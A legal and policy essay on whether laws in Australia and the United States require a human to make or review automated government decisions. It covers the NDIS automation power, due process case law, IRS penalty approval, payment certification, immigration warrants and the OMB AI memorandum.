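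The bill expressly allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations". iTnews reports that the term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. States of mind matter because Australian statutes often give an official a power only if the official "is satisfied" of something. The tax office, for instance, could cancel interest on some grounds only if satisfied that the taxpayer had taken reasonable action. In *Pintarich*, there was no decision because no human had reached a conclusion. Under the bill's wording, a program can form the required conclusion as well as produce the letter, which removes the argument that nobody was satisfied.

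The government said it would automate work such as processing claims and payments, and spoke of routine, low-value claims that meet clear criteria. Santow and Sacher, writing for UTS in June 2026, objected less to automating such claims than to the breadth of the power, which went far beyond the government's example and could extend to deciding what support a disabled person needs. The government would have to issue guidance on automated decisions, but the bill did not specify what the guidance must contain.

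They also criticised the bill's changes to review. A more senior officer normally reconsiders important NDIS decisions if the person affected asks. For automated decisions, the bill replaced this right with a power for the head of the agency to step in when they saw fit. Santow and Sacher warned that officials use similar powers over visas only in highly exceptional cases.

The House of Representatives amended the bill on 1 July. The agency must now publish details of "certain" automated arrangements on its website at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Seven days is hardly enough time to get a flawed system changed. An independent reviewer must examine the effects of the whole reform in 2029, including those on review and appeal rights.

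The Senate passed the bill with further amendments by 28 votes to 12 on 18 August, according to InDaily Queensland's *Sweeping NDIS changes get the green light* (2026). Parliament finished passing it the next day, the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026) reports. The health department's summary of the Senate changes, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists no changes to the automation power, so the power appears to have become law with the publication duty as its main addition. It is unconfirmed whether the final Act also kept the restriction on internal review. Ability News' *The end of the NDIS* reports that Senator David Pocock still considered the automation provisions unacceptable.

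Another of the Senate's changes requires the agency to tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a response, and then explain any decision to recover it. This gives people a chance to correct a false figure before the agency pursues them. The change would address Robodebt better if it also required an official to read the response.

The other creates a refusal that no person or computer makes. If the agency has not decided a request to reassess someone's support plan within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused. This is the reverse of Germany's deemed approvals, which favour the applicant when an office is slow. But the deemed refusal does let the person seek review instead of waiting indefinitely.

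### What Kate Chaney's bill would require

Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026, less than three weeks after the disability bill passed. Chaney's bill would set one mandatory standard for the federal government instead of separate clauses in dozens of statutes, and implement both Royal Commission recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*.

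For high-risk decisions, the bill would require human oversight and give people the power to override a computer's result. Anyone affected would have to be told that automation was involved and would have a right to a fast review. The Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of automated systems.

The override would directly address the aged-care problem, because an assessor who disagreed with the tool could change its score. It would do less about the jobseeker problem, where officers had a legal discretion but did not exercise it, partly because the system never prompted them to. A power to override helps only if someone looks at the result and considers whether to change it. The bill's effect would therefore depend heavily on what "oversight" requires of an official in each case, and on which decisions count as high-risk.

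The right to review would matter most in disability insurance, where the government's own bill had moved in the other direction. The register would address the lack of disclosure that the Information Commissioner's office found.

The bill is unlikely to pass. According to Chaney's website, the government was not expected to support it because the government is preparing its own safeguards. A spokesperson for Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said consultations were continuing so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". Until Parliament passes a framework, each agency's power to automate depends on its own statute, and an agency with a clause like section 6A can automate a new class of decisions without further approval from Parliament.

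## When no statute names a person: due process in the United States

The United States has no general law like Germany's Section 35a or Austria's approval rule. In *United States*, Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026) found no national legislation setting out what a public authority must do when it uses AI. Some statutes and White House memoranda name a human who must decide or review. Where none does, a person who wants an official to decide has to rely on the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

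Neither Congress nor a state legislature can repeal the Due Process Clauses by ordinary statute, whereas the German and Australian parliaments can lift their human-decision rules that way. This makes due process a stronger safeguard in one respect, but the clauses do not mention officials, signatures or machines, so it is unclear whether they require a person at all.

### What due process protects and demands

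The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) explains that property here includes many government benefits, such as veterans' and disability payments. The protection depends on entitlement, so it usually does not cover a grant that officials are free to refuse.

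This nearly reverses the German pattern of reserving discretionary decisions for people, since an American has the best claim to due process where the statute leaves the agency the least choice. (The Supreme Court has not settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection as people who already receive a benefit.)

Due process generally requires notice, a chance to be heard and a neutral decision-maker. The notice must give reasons that the recipient can understand, so a letter that contains only a risk score would probably fail. Neutrality means having no personal stake in the result. A program has no stake, but a contractor that sets the program's threshold and earns a fee on every fine may have one.

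In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York City had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The city had let them object in writing beforehand but offered a hearing only afterwards. The Court reasoned that someone with no other income may be unable to buy food while waiting, let alone pursue an appeal. Recipients had to be able to appear in person, speak and question the witnesses against them. The decision-maker had to be impartial, rely only on the evidence at the hearing and give reasons.

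The Court took a more economical approach in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge's disability benefits ended after officials had reviewed a questionnaire and medical reports and considered his written reply. He could have an oral hearing later, with back pay if he won. The Court held that this was enough, and set out three factors for deciding how much procedure is due:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
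2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of that safeguard.

None of the factors concerns who or what makes the decision. A human hearing is one possible safeguard, required under this test only if it would prevent enough errors to justify the burden of providing it.

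### The one who decides must hear

An older principle comes closer to requiring that a person make the decision. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock dealers at the Kansas City stockyards complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their maximum charges without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could take and summarise the evidence, but the person who made the decision had to consider it.

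If a program produces the result and an official signs it unread, the official has not heard the case in this sense. The principle seems to prohibit signing without reading, which other countries' approval rules may allow. But *Morgan* concerned a statute that required a full hearing, and the Court later made breaches hard to prove. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court ruled that the dealers should not have been allowed to question the Secretary about how he had studied the record. Courts now usually require strong evidence of bad faith before they allow such questions.

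Courts have also accepted very quick reviews. Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, describes *Albathani v. INS* (2003), in which a member of the Board of Immigration Appeals had decided more than 50 cases in a day, at about ten minutes each. That was too little time to review the record of the hearing, but a federal appeals court upheld the practice because of the board's caseload. By contrast, an Australian judge held that a minister who had spent 43 minutes on two cases with more than 700 pages of material had taken too little time to give them the thought the law required.

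Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals could test the principle. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an AI tool would read the hearing transcript and evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign it if they agreed. The state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes.

A referee who has read the transcript clearly decides the case, but one who spends only five minutes on the tool's recommendation may not be deciding it. *Albathani* suggests that a court might tolerate such a brief review. The plan also gives referees a reason to follow the tool's recommendation, because the department would investigate each time they did not.

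### A parking fine and a disability benefit

Suppose a city's cameras issue 100,000 parking fines a year at $60 each, and 2% are wrong because the system misreads a plate or the driver has sold the car. The private interest in each fine is small. Having an official spend five minutes checking each fine before it went out would take about 8,300 hours and, at $40 an hour, cost about $333,000. The 2,000 wrong fines total only $120,000, so the checks would cost more than they could save.

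Hearings on request are much cheaper. If 3,000 drivers contest their fines and each hearing takes 20 minutes, the city spends about $40,000. The Supreme Court has also allowed some delay before a hearing. In *City of Los Angeles v. David* (2003), a driver paid $134.50 to recover a towed car and waited 27 days for a hearing. The Court applied the *Mathews* factors and found no due process violation.

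Due process therefore probably allows a computer to issue the fine, as long as the driver can contest it. A person would very likely hear the challenge today, but no Supreme Court ruling requires this, and a city might argue that having a program recheck the photograph is enough. That argument would be fairly good for a misread plate but weaker for a driver who says a tree hid the sign, because the camera may not have recorded the tree.

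The figures change when a program ends disability benefits. Suppose it stops 10,000 people's payments of $1,500 a month, 5% of the terminations are wrong, and a hearing takes a year to arrange. The 500 people wrongly cut off go without $9 million while they wait. Having an official spend two hours reading each file, at $60 an hour, would cost $1.2 million. Even if officials caught only one error in five, they would prevent $1.8 million of the losses.

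This balancing test favours a human check before payments stop, although the claimant in *Mathews*, who received disability benefits, lost. The Court thought that medical reports were fairly reliable on paper, that disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and that back pay would repair much of the harm. But officials had read the file in that case, and the dispute was over whether they also had to hold an oral hearing. The Court did not consider a termination made without any official reading the file, so an agency could not safely rely on *Mathews* to justify one.

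The benefit therefore determines when in the process a human is likely to be needed. For disability insurance, the claimant should get a chance to reply in writing, probably to a person, before payments end, and an oral hearing afterwards. For welfare that people need to live on, *Goldberg* still requires the oral hearing before payments end. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observes that a "hearing" is hard to make sense of without a natural person who listens or reads the submissions. That argument is somewhat weaker now that software can take in testimony and respond to it, but a court would still have to extend every existing precedent to accept a hearing with no human on the government's side.

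### The cases nearest the question

No court in the leading cases has held that the decision-maker must be human, but several have come close, and their opinions show what worries judges.

In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a federal appeals court upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's pollution limits for new coal-fired power plants. The agency had used a computer model to estimate the effects of different limits. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman read the ruling as requiring an agency to open its use of a model to public comment, identify the uncertainties and keep responsibility for the decision. The case concerned a general rule, not an individual's benefit or licence, and the court asked whether the agency had acted arbitrarily. An agency could keep responsibility by approving a program once, as Austria now allows, without having an official look at each case.

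In *Nordberg v. Massachusetts Department of Education* (2011), a state trial court distinguished *Costle* because a computer system had made the decision autonomously, and held the decision invalid. Of these cases, this one comes closest to rejecting a decision because a machine made it. But the ruling does not bind other courts, and it applied the *Costle* standard, not a constitutional right to a human decision-maker.

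*Estate of Jacobs v. Gillespie* arose from cuts to home care for disabled people in Arkansas. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman report that in 2016 the federal district court applied the state's administrative procedure act and set a stricter standard for systems that determine the outcome, requiring the agency to understand its model and be able to explain why the model reached a result. A person must therefore know how the system works but need not decide each case. In the same year, a federal court in Idaho held in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state's automated system for medical assistance had violated beneficiaries' due-process rights.

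*State v. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known case. A Wisconsin judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program, before sentencing Eric Loomis to prison. Loomis objected that he could not examine the secret formula and that the score was based on data about groups. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge, partly because he could check the personal information used to calculate the score. But the court also said that a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely be supervised in the community.

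Huq reads this as ruling out full automation and requiring a human judge. That is a fair inference, but the court was not reviewing a fully automated sentence. The condition is also not hard to satisfy on paper, because a judge who always follows the score can list other reasons. The score can be the real decision, as in the SCHUFA ruling. Landau and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who must refuse anyone scoring 580 or less.

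Teachers did better in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district used a private company's formula to rate teachers by their students' test results, and teachers with low ratings could lose their jobs. The company kept its formula secret, so teachers could not check whether a data or coding mistake had lowered their scores. Correcting one score could also change others, which made the district reluctant to correct any. A federal judge refused to dismiss the due-process claim before trial. The parties settled, and the district agreed not to use such scores to fire teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

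The two secrecy cases are hard to reconcile fully. The Wisconsin court found it enough that Loomis could check his data, though not the calculation. The Houston judge thought that teachers needed a way to check the calculation too. One difference is that a judge could set Loomis's score aside. But the Houston judge did not say that due process required a human evaluation, and a formula that teachers could verify might have satisfied it.

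Michigan came closer to removing people from the process altogether. Pasquale recounts that the state used its MIDAS program to accuse more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud and bill them about five times the original benefits, and that 93% of the charges later proved wrong. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed due-process claims against state officials to proceed. The claims were mainly that people had received no notice and no chance to respond, so even here the court did not have to decide whether a human was essential.

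In 2021, Pasquale knew of no definitive court ruling on the question. The 2026 survey by Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman still treats it as a scholarly debate and cites no later ruling that settles it. On this record, a court is more likely to require that a person be able to reconsider a serious decision on request than to require that a person make the initial decision.

### Whether due process should require a person

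**The case that no legal barrier exists.** In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that automated decisions would pass the *Mathews* test quite easily if they reduced errors and cost less. They question whether human judgement is a safe baseline. A 2011 study of the busiest judges in one Social Security office, for example, found that the share of disability claims they granted ranged from under 10% to over 90%. Coglianese and Lai want agencies to open the design of their systems to peer review and public comment. They also suggest that due process might one day require algorithms. *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, similarly suggests that the public may come to want algorithmic decisions.

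Michigan discovered its system's error rate only after automating, and the errors harmed people it had accused. Even a low average error rate does not help someone whose circumstances the program was not designed to consider. Landau and colleagues point out that if the law's standard is "medical necessity", a claimant must be able to raise medical facts that the automated process left out. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more generally that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations, which comparing error rates does not capture.

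Coglianese accepts part of this. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), he warns that an automated government might be more accurate and accountable but less empathic, and says that people must still have chances to speak to a human and have their difficulties acknowledged. That human would not necessarily have the power to change the result.

Pasquale argues that, in all but the most trivial or routine cases, due process has four core features: a chance to explain one's case, a judgement by a human, an explanation of that judgement and an appeal. He relies on *Morgan* and on the fact that all the precedents involve humans dealing with humans. He also draws on the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who argue that in a democracy those who judge should be liable to be judged in the same way. An official who ends someone's benefits could also lose an income and can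 understand what that means, but a program cannot be in that position, however accurate it is.

The argument from precedent is the weaker part. Judges wrote about human decision-makers because there were no others, so their silence about machines shows little about what they would have required. Justice Kerr, dissenting in *Pintarich*, the Australian tax case, made a similar objection.

Huq also challenges the argument from dignity. A rushed official may rank a claimant in minutes, discuss their failings in front of others or dislike them, and some people would find an impersonal program less humiliating. This is plausible for a routine welfare form, but less persuasive for someone who disputes an accusation of fraud and wants another person to believe them.

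**Doubts about a general right.** Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision, based on accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider effects on society. He concludes that none supports a general right. Because people already choose a machine-learning system's data and goals, he thinks the dispute is about when a human takes part, especially whether one reviews the result afterwards. He would not use machines for ethical judgements or matters with too little data. Elsewhere he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that uses sound data, meets industry standards and respects due process, privacy and equality.

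In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) reaches a similar view from European law. He examines the reasons for such a right, from accuracy to dignity, and finds that it has failed on all of them. He wants the law to foster human agency by means other than a person in the loop.

One of Huq's own examples is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. A system can be well calibrated across many applicants and still be wrong about Taylor. She could explain the mistake to an official in a sentence, but she would need data she did not have, and an expert to analyse it, to prove that the system was badly calibrated.

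Huq also recognises that human decisions can restrain a government, because they make each use of state power more expensive and leave room for judgement that lawmakers cannot fully control. He thinks this is a reason to design institutions carefully, not a basis for an individual right, since it would be odd for a check on government to depend on which individuals happen to invoke it. That seems right, and it means due process is better suited to protecting a claimant than to giving an official the chance to refuse an unlawful order.

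**New procedures for automated systems.** *Technological Due Process* (Citron 2008) is mainly about whether the old procedures still work, and less about who decides. Programmers inevitably alter a policy when they turn it into code, in effect making new rules without the public consultation that rulemaking normally requires. The program then applies those rules to individuals without the notice that a fair hearing needs. Because of automation bias, a human hearing officer may not help much. Citron proposed an inquisitorial model, which relies on quality control rather than claimants to find errors.

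She also argued that the *Mathews* test weighs costs badly. Suppose it costs $200,000 to find out how a program works, and the program has wrongly taken $2,000 from each of 1,000 people. The investigation costs 100 times what is at stake in any single case, but it would recover $2 million across all of them.

A court can still count all 1,000 losses, because under *Mathews* judges consider the general run of cases and not one claimant's. The Houston and Idaho cases also show that judges can fault an automated system under existing doctrine. But both cases came after the systems were in use, and affected people had to organise a lawsuit first, which is the burden Citron wanted to reduce. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes keeping the individual's role in challenging decisions but adapting it, through a right to contest AI decisions modelled on due process.

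### When a person can sign the right away

People can waive due-process rights if they do so voluntarily and knowingly. In *D. H. Overmyer Co. v. Frick Co.* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld a company's agreement to let its creditor obtain a judgment without notice or a hearing. The company had its own lawyers and received easier payment terms in return. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* the same year, the Court found no valid waiver by people who had bought household goods on credit and signed printed forms that let the seller take the goods back. The forms did not clearly mention a hearing, and the buyers had no real chance to bargain.

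A driver who pays a parking fine gives up the right to a hearing knowing what the decision is and what it costs, but someone who signs a waiver when applying for benefits does not know which future decision it will affect. Several states also allow unions to waive the right on behalf of public employees.

In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a legislature that creates a property right may not also decide how little procedure protects it. A statute that granted disability benefits "until a computer ends them" would therefore not remove the claimant's right to due process.

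Pasquale worries that a state might instead offer a separate bargain. In his example, a disability claimant gets an extra $20 a month and in return lets the state search their social media for signs that they can work. A machine-learning program decides whether they are fit to work, and they cannot appeal. The extra money comes to $240 a year. If the benefit is $1,500 a month, wrongly losing it for two months costs the claimant more than 12 years of the extra payments.

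Pasquale gives several reasons why courts should refuse to enforce such a bargain. Claimants cannot judge the risk because they cannot inspect the program, and those in urgent need of money are likely to discount a loss that may come years later. The bargain also affects people who reject it. Once most claimants have accepted, officials may wonder what the others have to hide, and refusal could become a warning sign in a fraud program. Pasquale compares this to job applicants who list their grades. Once enough of them do, employers assume the worst about the rest, and eventually almost everyone has to disclose their grades.

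The legal basis would be the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which sometimes stops the government from requiring people to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. Courts have applied it so inconsistently that the outcome would be hard to predict. They also allow defendants to give up a jury trial in exchange for a shorter sentence, which puts much more pressure on people than an offer of $20 does.

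There is a reasonable case for allowing some waivers. A disabled applicant who faces a long wait for an official might sensibly prefer a program that could approve the claim today, and a complete ban would take that choice away. But the applicant can get a fast approval without giving up the right to a human hearing if the claim is denied or the benefit later ends. A legislature could allow automated approvals and make any waiver valid only after the person has received a specific decision against them, with reasons. Few people would then give up the right for little in return, because they would know what they were losing.

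## Statutes and orders that name a human signer in the United States, and who can waive them

Some American statutes and regulations name a human decision-maker for particular kinds of decisions, though the Constitution may not require one. A supervisor must approve certain tax penalties, an official must certify federal payments, and only listed officers may issue immigration warrants. How much these rules protect people depends on what the official must check and who can waive the requirement.

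### A supervisor's approval for tax penalties

Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Sec. 6751 Procedural requirements*, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may not assess a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the person who initially determined it has "personally approved (in writing)" that determination. A designated higher official can approve it instead. Congress added the rule in 1998 to stop agents from pressuring taxpayers to settle by threatening unjustified penalties.

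The rule does not cover the standard additions for filing late, paying late or paying too little estimated tax. It also exempts "any other penalty automatically calculated through electronic means", a phrase the Tax Court interpreted in *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019).

Craig and Maria Walquist claimed an invented deduction of $87,648 on their 2014 tax return, labeled a "Remand for Lawful Money Reduction". An IRS program compared the return with other records, calculated that they owed another $13,832 and added a 20% penalty for a substantial understatement. In July 2017 it sent them a letter giving them 30 days to reply, and when they did not, it issued a formal notice in August. According to the opinion, reprinted in Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* (2019), no human examiner reviewed the penalty before the notice went out.

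The court held that the penalty needed no supervisor's approval because a formula determined both whether it applied and its amount. The penalty applied if the understatement exceeded the greater of $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax. The judge added that a penalty no human had seen could hardly be used as a bargaining chip.

This reasoning is persuasive for a penalty that depends on arithmetic, but the court heard no serious argument against it. The Walquists had no lawyer, claimed that US currency was not lawful money and did not appear for trial. The court fined them $12,500 for frivolous arguments. However, the IRS reduced the additional tax to $12,220 and the penalty to $2,444 in its answer to their petition.

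Under the ruling, an agency that takes the examiner out of the process no longer has to obtain approval. If an examiner had proposed the same $2,766 penalty, a supervisor would have had to approve it. According to the IRS manual, quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Lesson from the Tax Court Supervisory Approval of Automated Penalties* (2023), the system eliminates examiners' involvement entirely when the taxpayer does not reply.

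The Tax Court has since extended *Walquist* to a penalty that depends on intent, not just a simple formula. An order reprinted in Tax Notes' *No Approval Required for Automatically Calculated Penalty* applied the case to section 6721(e), which penalizes intentional disregard of the duty to file certain information returns. The taxpayer had not answered a letter and a program determined the penalty, so no supervisor had to approve it. According to TaxProf Blog, the IRS's process for section 6721 penalties may differ in an important way from the one in *Walquist*, so this extension is open to challenge.

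### When a taxpayer's reply brings a person back

For penalties assessed on or after 23 December 2024, Treasury regulations define the exemption. Under *Supervisory and higher level official approval for penalties*, a penalty counts as automatically calculated if an IRS program automatically generates the notice that proposes it. If the taxpayer challenges the penalty, or the tax it is based on, and an employee considers the challenge before the assessment, the penalty loses that status and a supervisor must approve it.

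The reply has to raise a challenge. In one of the regulation's examples, a taxpayer responds to the notice by asking for more time, gets it and then sends nothing further. The penalty still counts as automatic, even though someone at the IRS may well have read the request.

A supervisor can approve a penalty in any writing that shows assent, including an electronic one, without a signature or particular words. In one example, a supervisor's signature on a cover memorandum sending a disputed case to the appeals office counts as approval of the penalty. The Treasury also declined to require timestamped digital signatures, which it thought would go beyond the statute, according to EY (2025). The regulation does not specify what the supervisor must read.

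Few penalties reach a supervisor. The IRS imposed 43.5 million penalties on individuals, estates and trusts over income tax in fiscal year 2024. More than 98% of them were for late payment, late filing, underpaid estimated tax or bad checks, which the IRS generally penalizes by computer, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), an independent office within the IRS. The office accepts automation for mechanical penalties such as late filing, and supervisors would probably add little by reviewing the 22.4 million late-payment penalties.

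The office objects to automated findings of negligence. The negligence penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax, and it depends on whether the taxpayer made a reasonable attempt to comply. An IRS program proposes the penalty when, for example, a taxpayer appears to have left out income reported by a third party for the second year in a row.

Suppose a nurse leaves $5,000 of agency pay off her tax return two years in a row because the agency sent its tax forms to an old address. At a tax rate of 22%, she owes $1,100 for the second year, and the penalty adds $220. If she explains this in reply to the notice, an employee must consider her explanation and a supervisor must approve any penalty. But if she has moved again and never receives the notice, the computer's finding of negligence stands. The program cannot detect innocent explanations, and people who have them may be among the least likely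 to reply.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service wants Congress to require supervisory approval for negligence penalties even when they are automatic. In 2024, the Treasury instead asked Congress to exempt all accuracy-related penalties, including those for negligence, from supervisory approval.

A third proposal, the *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act* (2025), would change only when a supervisor must approve a penalty. It would require approval before the IRS first writes to the taxpayer about the penalty, which would stop supervisors from approving penalties after agents have used them as threats. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 1 December 2025, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service reported that it was pending in the Senate in January 2026. Because the bill would keep the exemption for automatic penalties but require earlier approval for all others, it would give the IRS another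 reason to automate.

### Officials who answer for payments with their own money

Federal law is much stricter about government payments. The U.S. Code section *Vouchers* allows an executive-branch official to pay out money only on a voucher certified by the agency head or an employee the head has authorised in writing. Another section, *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials*, makes the certifier responsible for the facts stated in the voucher and its records, the calculation, and the legality of the payment. The certifier must repay any payment that is illegal or incorrect because of a misleading certificate.

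Certifying officers can be liable for small sums. In *Mr. Jeffrey Elmore* (2007), a defence agency asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to relieve an officer of liability for four improper purchases totalling $402.81.

No one can personally examine every payment a large agency makes. GAO's fiscal manual, GAO (1993), says that certifying officers must rely on automated systems and colleagues. Their liability stays the same, and they need a reason to believe the controls work, such as regular tests. The manual also lets agencies check small vouchers by sampling, and an officer who relies on the sampling in good faith is not liable for an error in a voucher that nobody examined.

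A machine therefore may not certify a payment, though it can do nearly all the checking. An electronic signature must be unique to the officer and under that officer's sole control. The Treasury Department's current rules, *Requirements For Scheduling Payments Disbursed By The Bureau Of The Fiscal Service*, require certifying officers to be government employees, pass an exam and renew their designation every year. A contractor may enter the payment data but may not certify the payment, and no one may do both for the same account. An agency head can delegate the power to certify, but only to a named employee whose credentials the Treasury has on file.

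Liability also gives officers a reason to ask questions early. In 2002, four certifying officers at the Department of Transportation worried about a new system for recording airport screeners' hours. They expected that one senior official at each airport would approve up to 1,000 timesheets for people the official did not supervise. The law let the certifying officers ask GAO for a ruling before they certified any payments.

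GAO's *Transportation Security Administration's Proposed Time and Attendance System* (2002) found the design acceptable because first-line supervisors, who worked near the screeners, would approve the hours first. The senior official could then rely on the system's controls. GAO repeated that certifying officers are strictly and automatically liable for improper payments, but it can relieve an officer who relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth with reasonable diligence. This model is useful for a drafter who must allow batch approval, because a person with first-hand knowledge still checks each entry and someone outside the executive decides whether to excuse a mistake.

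But the rule protects public money, not the person who depends on a payment. The certifying officer may owe the government $1,500 if a program wrongly pays a man that amount, but no officer is liable if it wrongly ends his $1,500 benefit, because there is no payment to certify. A careful official therefore has more reason to stop a doubtful payment than to question a doubtful termination.

Recent policy adds to that pressure. A March 2025 executive order, *Protecting America's Bank Account Against Fraud, Waste, and Abuse*, requires agencies, through their certifying officers, to comply with the Treasury's checks before certification. In 2026 the House passed the *Pre-Payment Fraud Prevention and Treasury Data Access Act*, which would write such checks into statute. Officials would have to screen payees against "Do Not Pay", a Treasury system that draws on several databases, to check, for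 instance, whether a payee has died.

The bill would loosen one safeguard. A 1988 act bars agencies from cutting off someone's benefits because of a computer match until they have verified the match and let the person respond, as The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* explains. Under the bill, some Treasury checks would no longer count as matches for this purpose, for example when the system returns only a yes or no and the agency deletes the result within 30 days.

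In return, the bill would forbid officials to act against anyone solely on information from Do Not Pay. They would also have to "make an independent judgment" about whether to certify a payment or pursue its recovery, whereas the tax rule requires only a supervisor's assent. The duty to verify a person's eligibility is weaker, since it applies only "when necessary or appropriate" or when other law requires it. It is unconfirmed whether the Senate has acted on the bill.

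### Immigration warrants that no judge signs

When federal immigration officers arrest someone the government wants to deport, they usually rely on an administrative warrant, issued by an executive branch official rather than a judge. The Immigration and Nationality Act provides for arrest on such a warrant, and federal regulations list the officers who may issue one, from district directors to supervisory deportation officers. Separate provisions cover warrants of removal, which authorise officers to carry out a final deportation order.

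The officer who issues an arrest warrant must find probable cause to believe that the person is removable from the country. One of the grounds the officer can tick on the standard form is a fingerprint or other biometric match, together with a check of federal databases that indicates the person has no lawful status. The officer may therefore rely entirely on computer results. A removal warrant requires less judgment, because the main question is whether there is a final order against the person.

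Because the regulation lists job titles, a program can't issue a warrant in its own name. But the list ends with any other officer or employee to whom the Department of Homeland Security delegates the power, so the department can add signers without an act of Congress, though it can't delegate the power to a computer. The statute also lets officers arrest someone without a warrant if they have reason to believe the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before they can get one.

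| Rule | What the signer must check | Can software take the signer's place? | Who else may sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax penalties | Nothing specific; written assent is enough | Yes, if a program proposes the penalty and the taxpayer does not contest it | A designated higher official |
| Federal payments | The facts, the calculation and the legality of the payment | No, but the signer may rely on software that works reliably | An employee whom the agency head has authorised in writing |
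| Immigration arrest warrants | Probable cause that the person is removable | No, but a database match can supply the grounds | Any officer to whom the department has delegated the power |

The payment rule places the heaviest duties on its signer, and the tax rule places the lightest. Immigration warrants restrict personal liberty, yet their signers have no comparable duty to pay for mistakes. For example, an officer who signs a warrant for the wrong man because of a faulty database entry does not automatically owe him anything.

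### The medical expert whom Social Security left out

Social Security disability claims show how an agency can remove a human step by changing its own regulations. State agencies make the first decision on these claims for the federal government. A disability examiner, who is not a doctor, normally decides together with a medical or psychological consultant.

Starting in 2010, the Social Security Administration let examiners grant some claims without a medical expert's review if they agreed that the evidence supported the claim in full. Software flagged these claims as very likely to succeed, either because a statistical model gave them a high score or because the applicant reported a condition that almost always qualifies, such as certain aggressive cancers.

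A person still made each decision, and the expert could be left out only when the claim was granted in full. This limited the harm to applicants. If the software missed a strong claim, it still went through the ordinary procedure, only more slowly. If the software flagged a weak claim, the examiner could still decline to grant it without the expert. The main risk was to public money, since an examiner without medical training might trust the flag too readily.

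Congress later restored the expert's role through the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015, which requires the agency to make every reasonable effort to have a qualified doctor, psychiatrist or psychologist complete the medical part of the review before an initial decision. The agency had been able to drop the consultant because only a regulation required one in these cases. It cannot waive this statutory requirement in the same way, although "every reasonable effort" leaves some room when experts are scarce.

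### A White House memorandum that agencies can waive

The closest thing to a government-wide rule on human review of AI decisions is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued on 3 April 2025, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. It replaced the Biden administration's memorandum.

The memorandum's main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. These include decisions about civil liberties, privacy, health and access to housing, insurance, credit and employment (ML Strategies, 2025). A program that recommends ending a disability benefit would very likely qualify. The IRS program in *Walquist* might not, because the memorandum's definition of AI leaves out systems that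 only follow rules written by people. The memorandum also exempts AI in national security systems, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*.

Agencies must test high-impact AI systems before using them, assess and monitor their effects, and train the people who operate them. Human oversight must include suitable ways to intervene, and people affected by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency must pause or stop a system that does not meet the requirements, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The OMB memorandum does not require an official to approve each decision, so its requirements are closest to human review on request.

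Each agency's Chief AI Officer can waive these requirements for a particular system. The officer must first assess that system's risks and find in writing that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall or unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office, reassess it every year and publish a summary with the reasons.

The first ground makes sense because patients might die if a hospital's warning system had to wait for a person to confirm each alert. The second is easier to abuse. A benefits agency with a large backlog, which may be why it bought the software, could argue that human review impedes its critical work.

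It also matters which official can waive the requirements. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman report that the Trump administration wants Chief AI Officers to focus on removing barriers to government use of AI. The same person is therefore responsible for spreading AI through the agency and for deciding when to waive the safeguards on it. GAO's power to relieve certifying officers is better placed because GAO does not run the payment systems.

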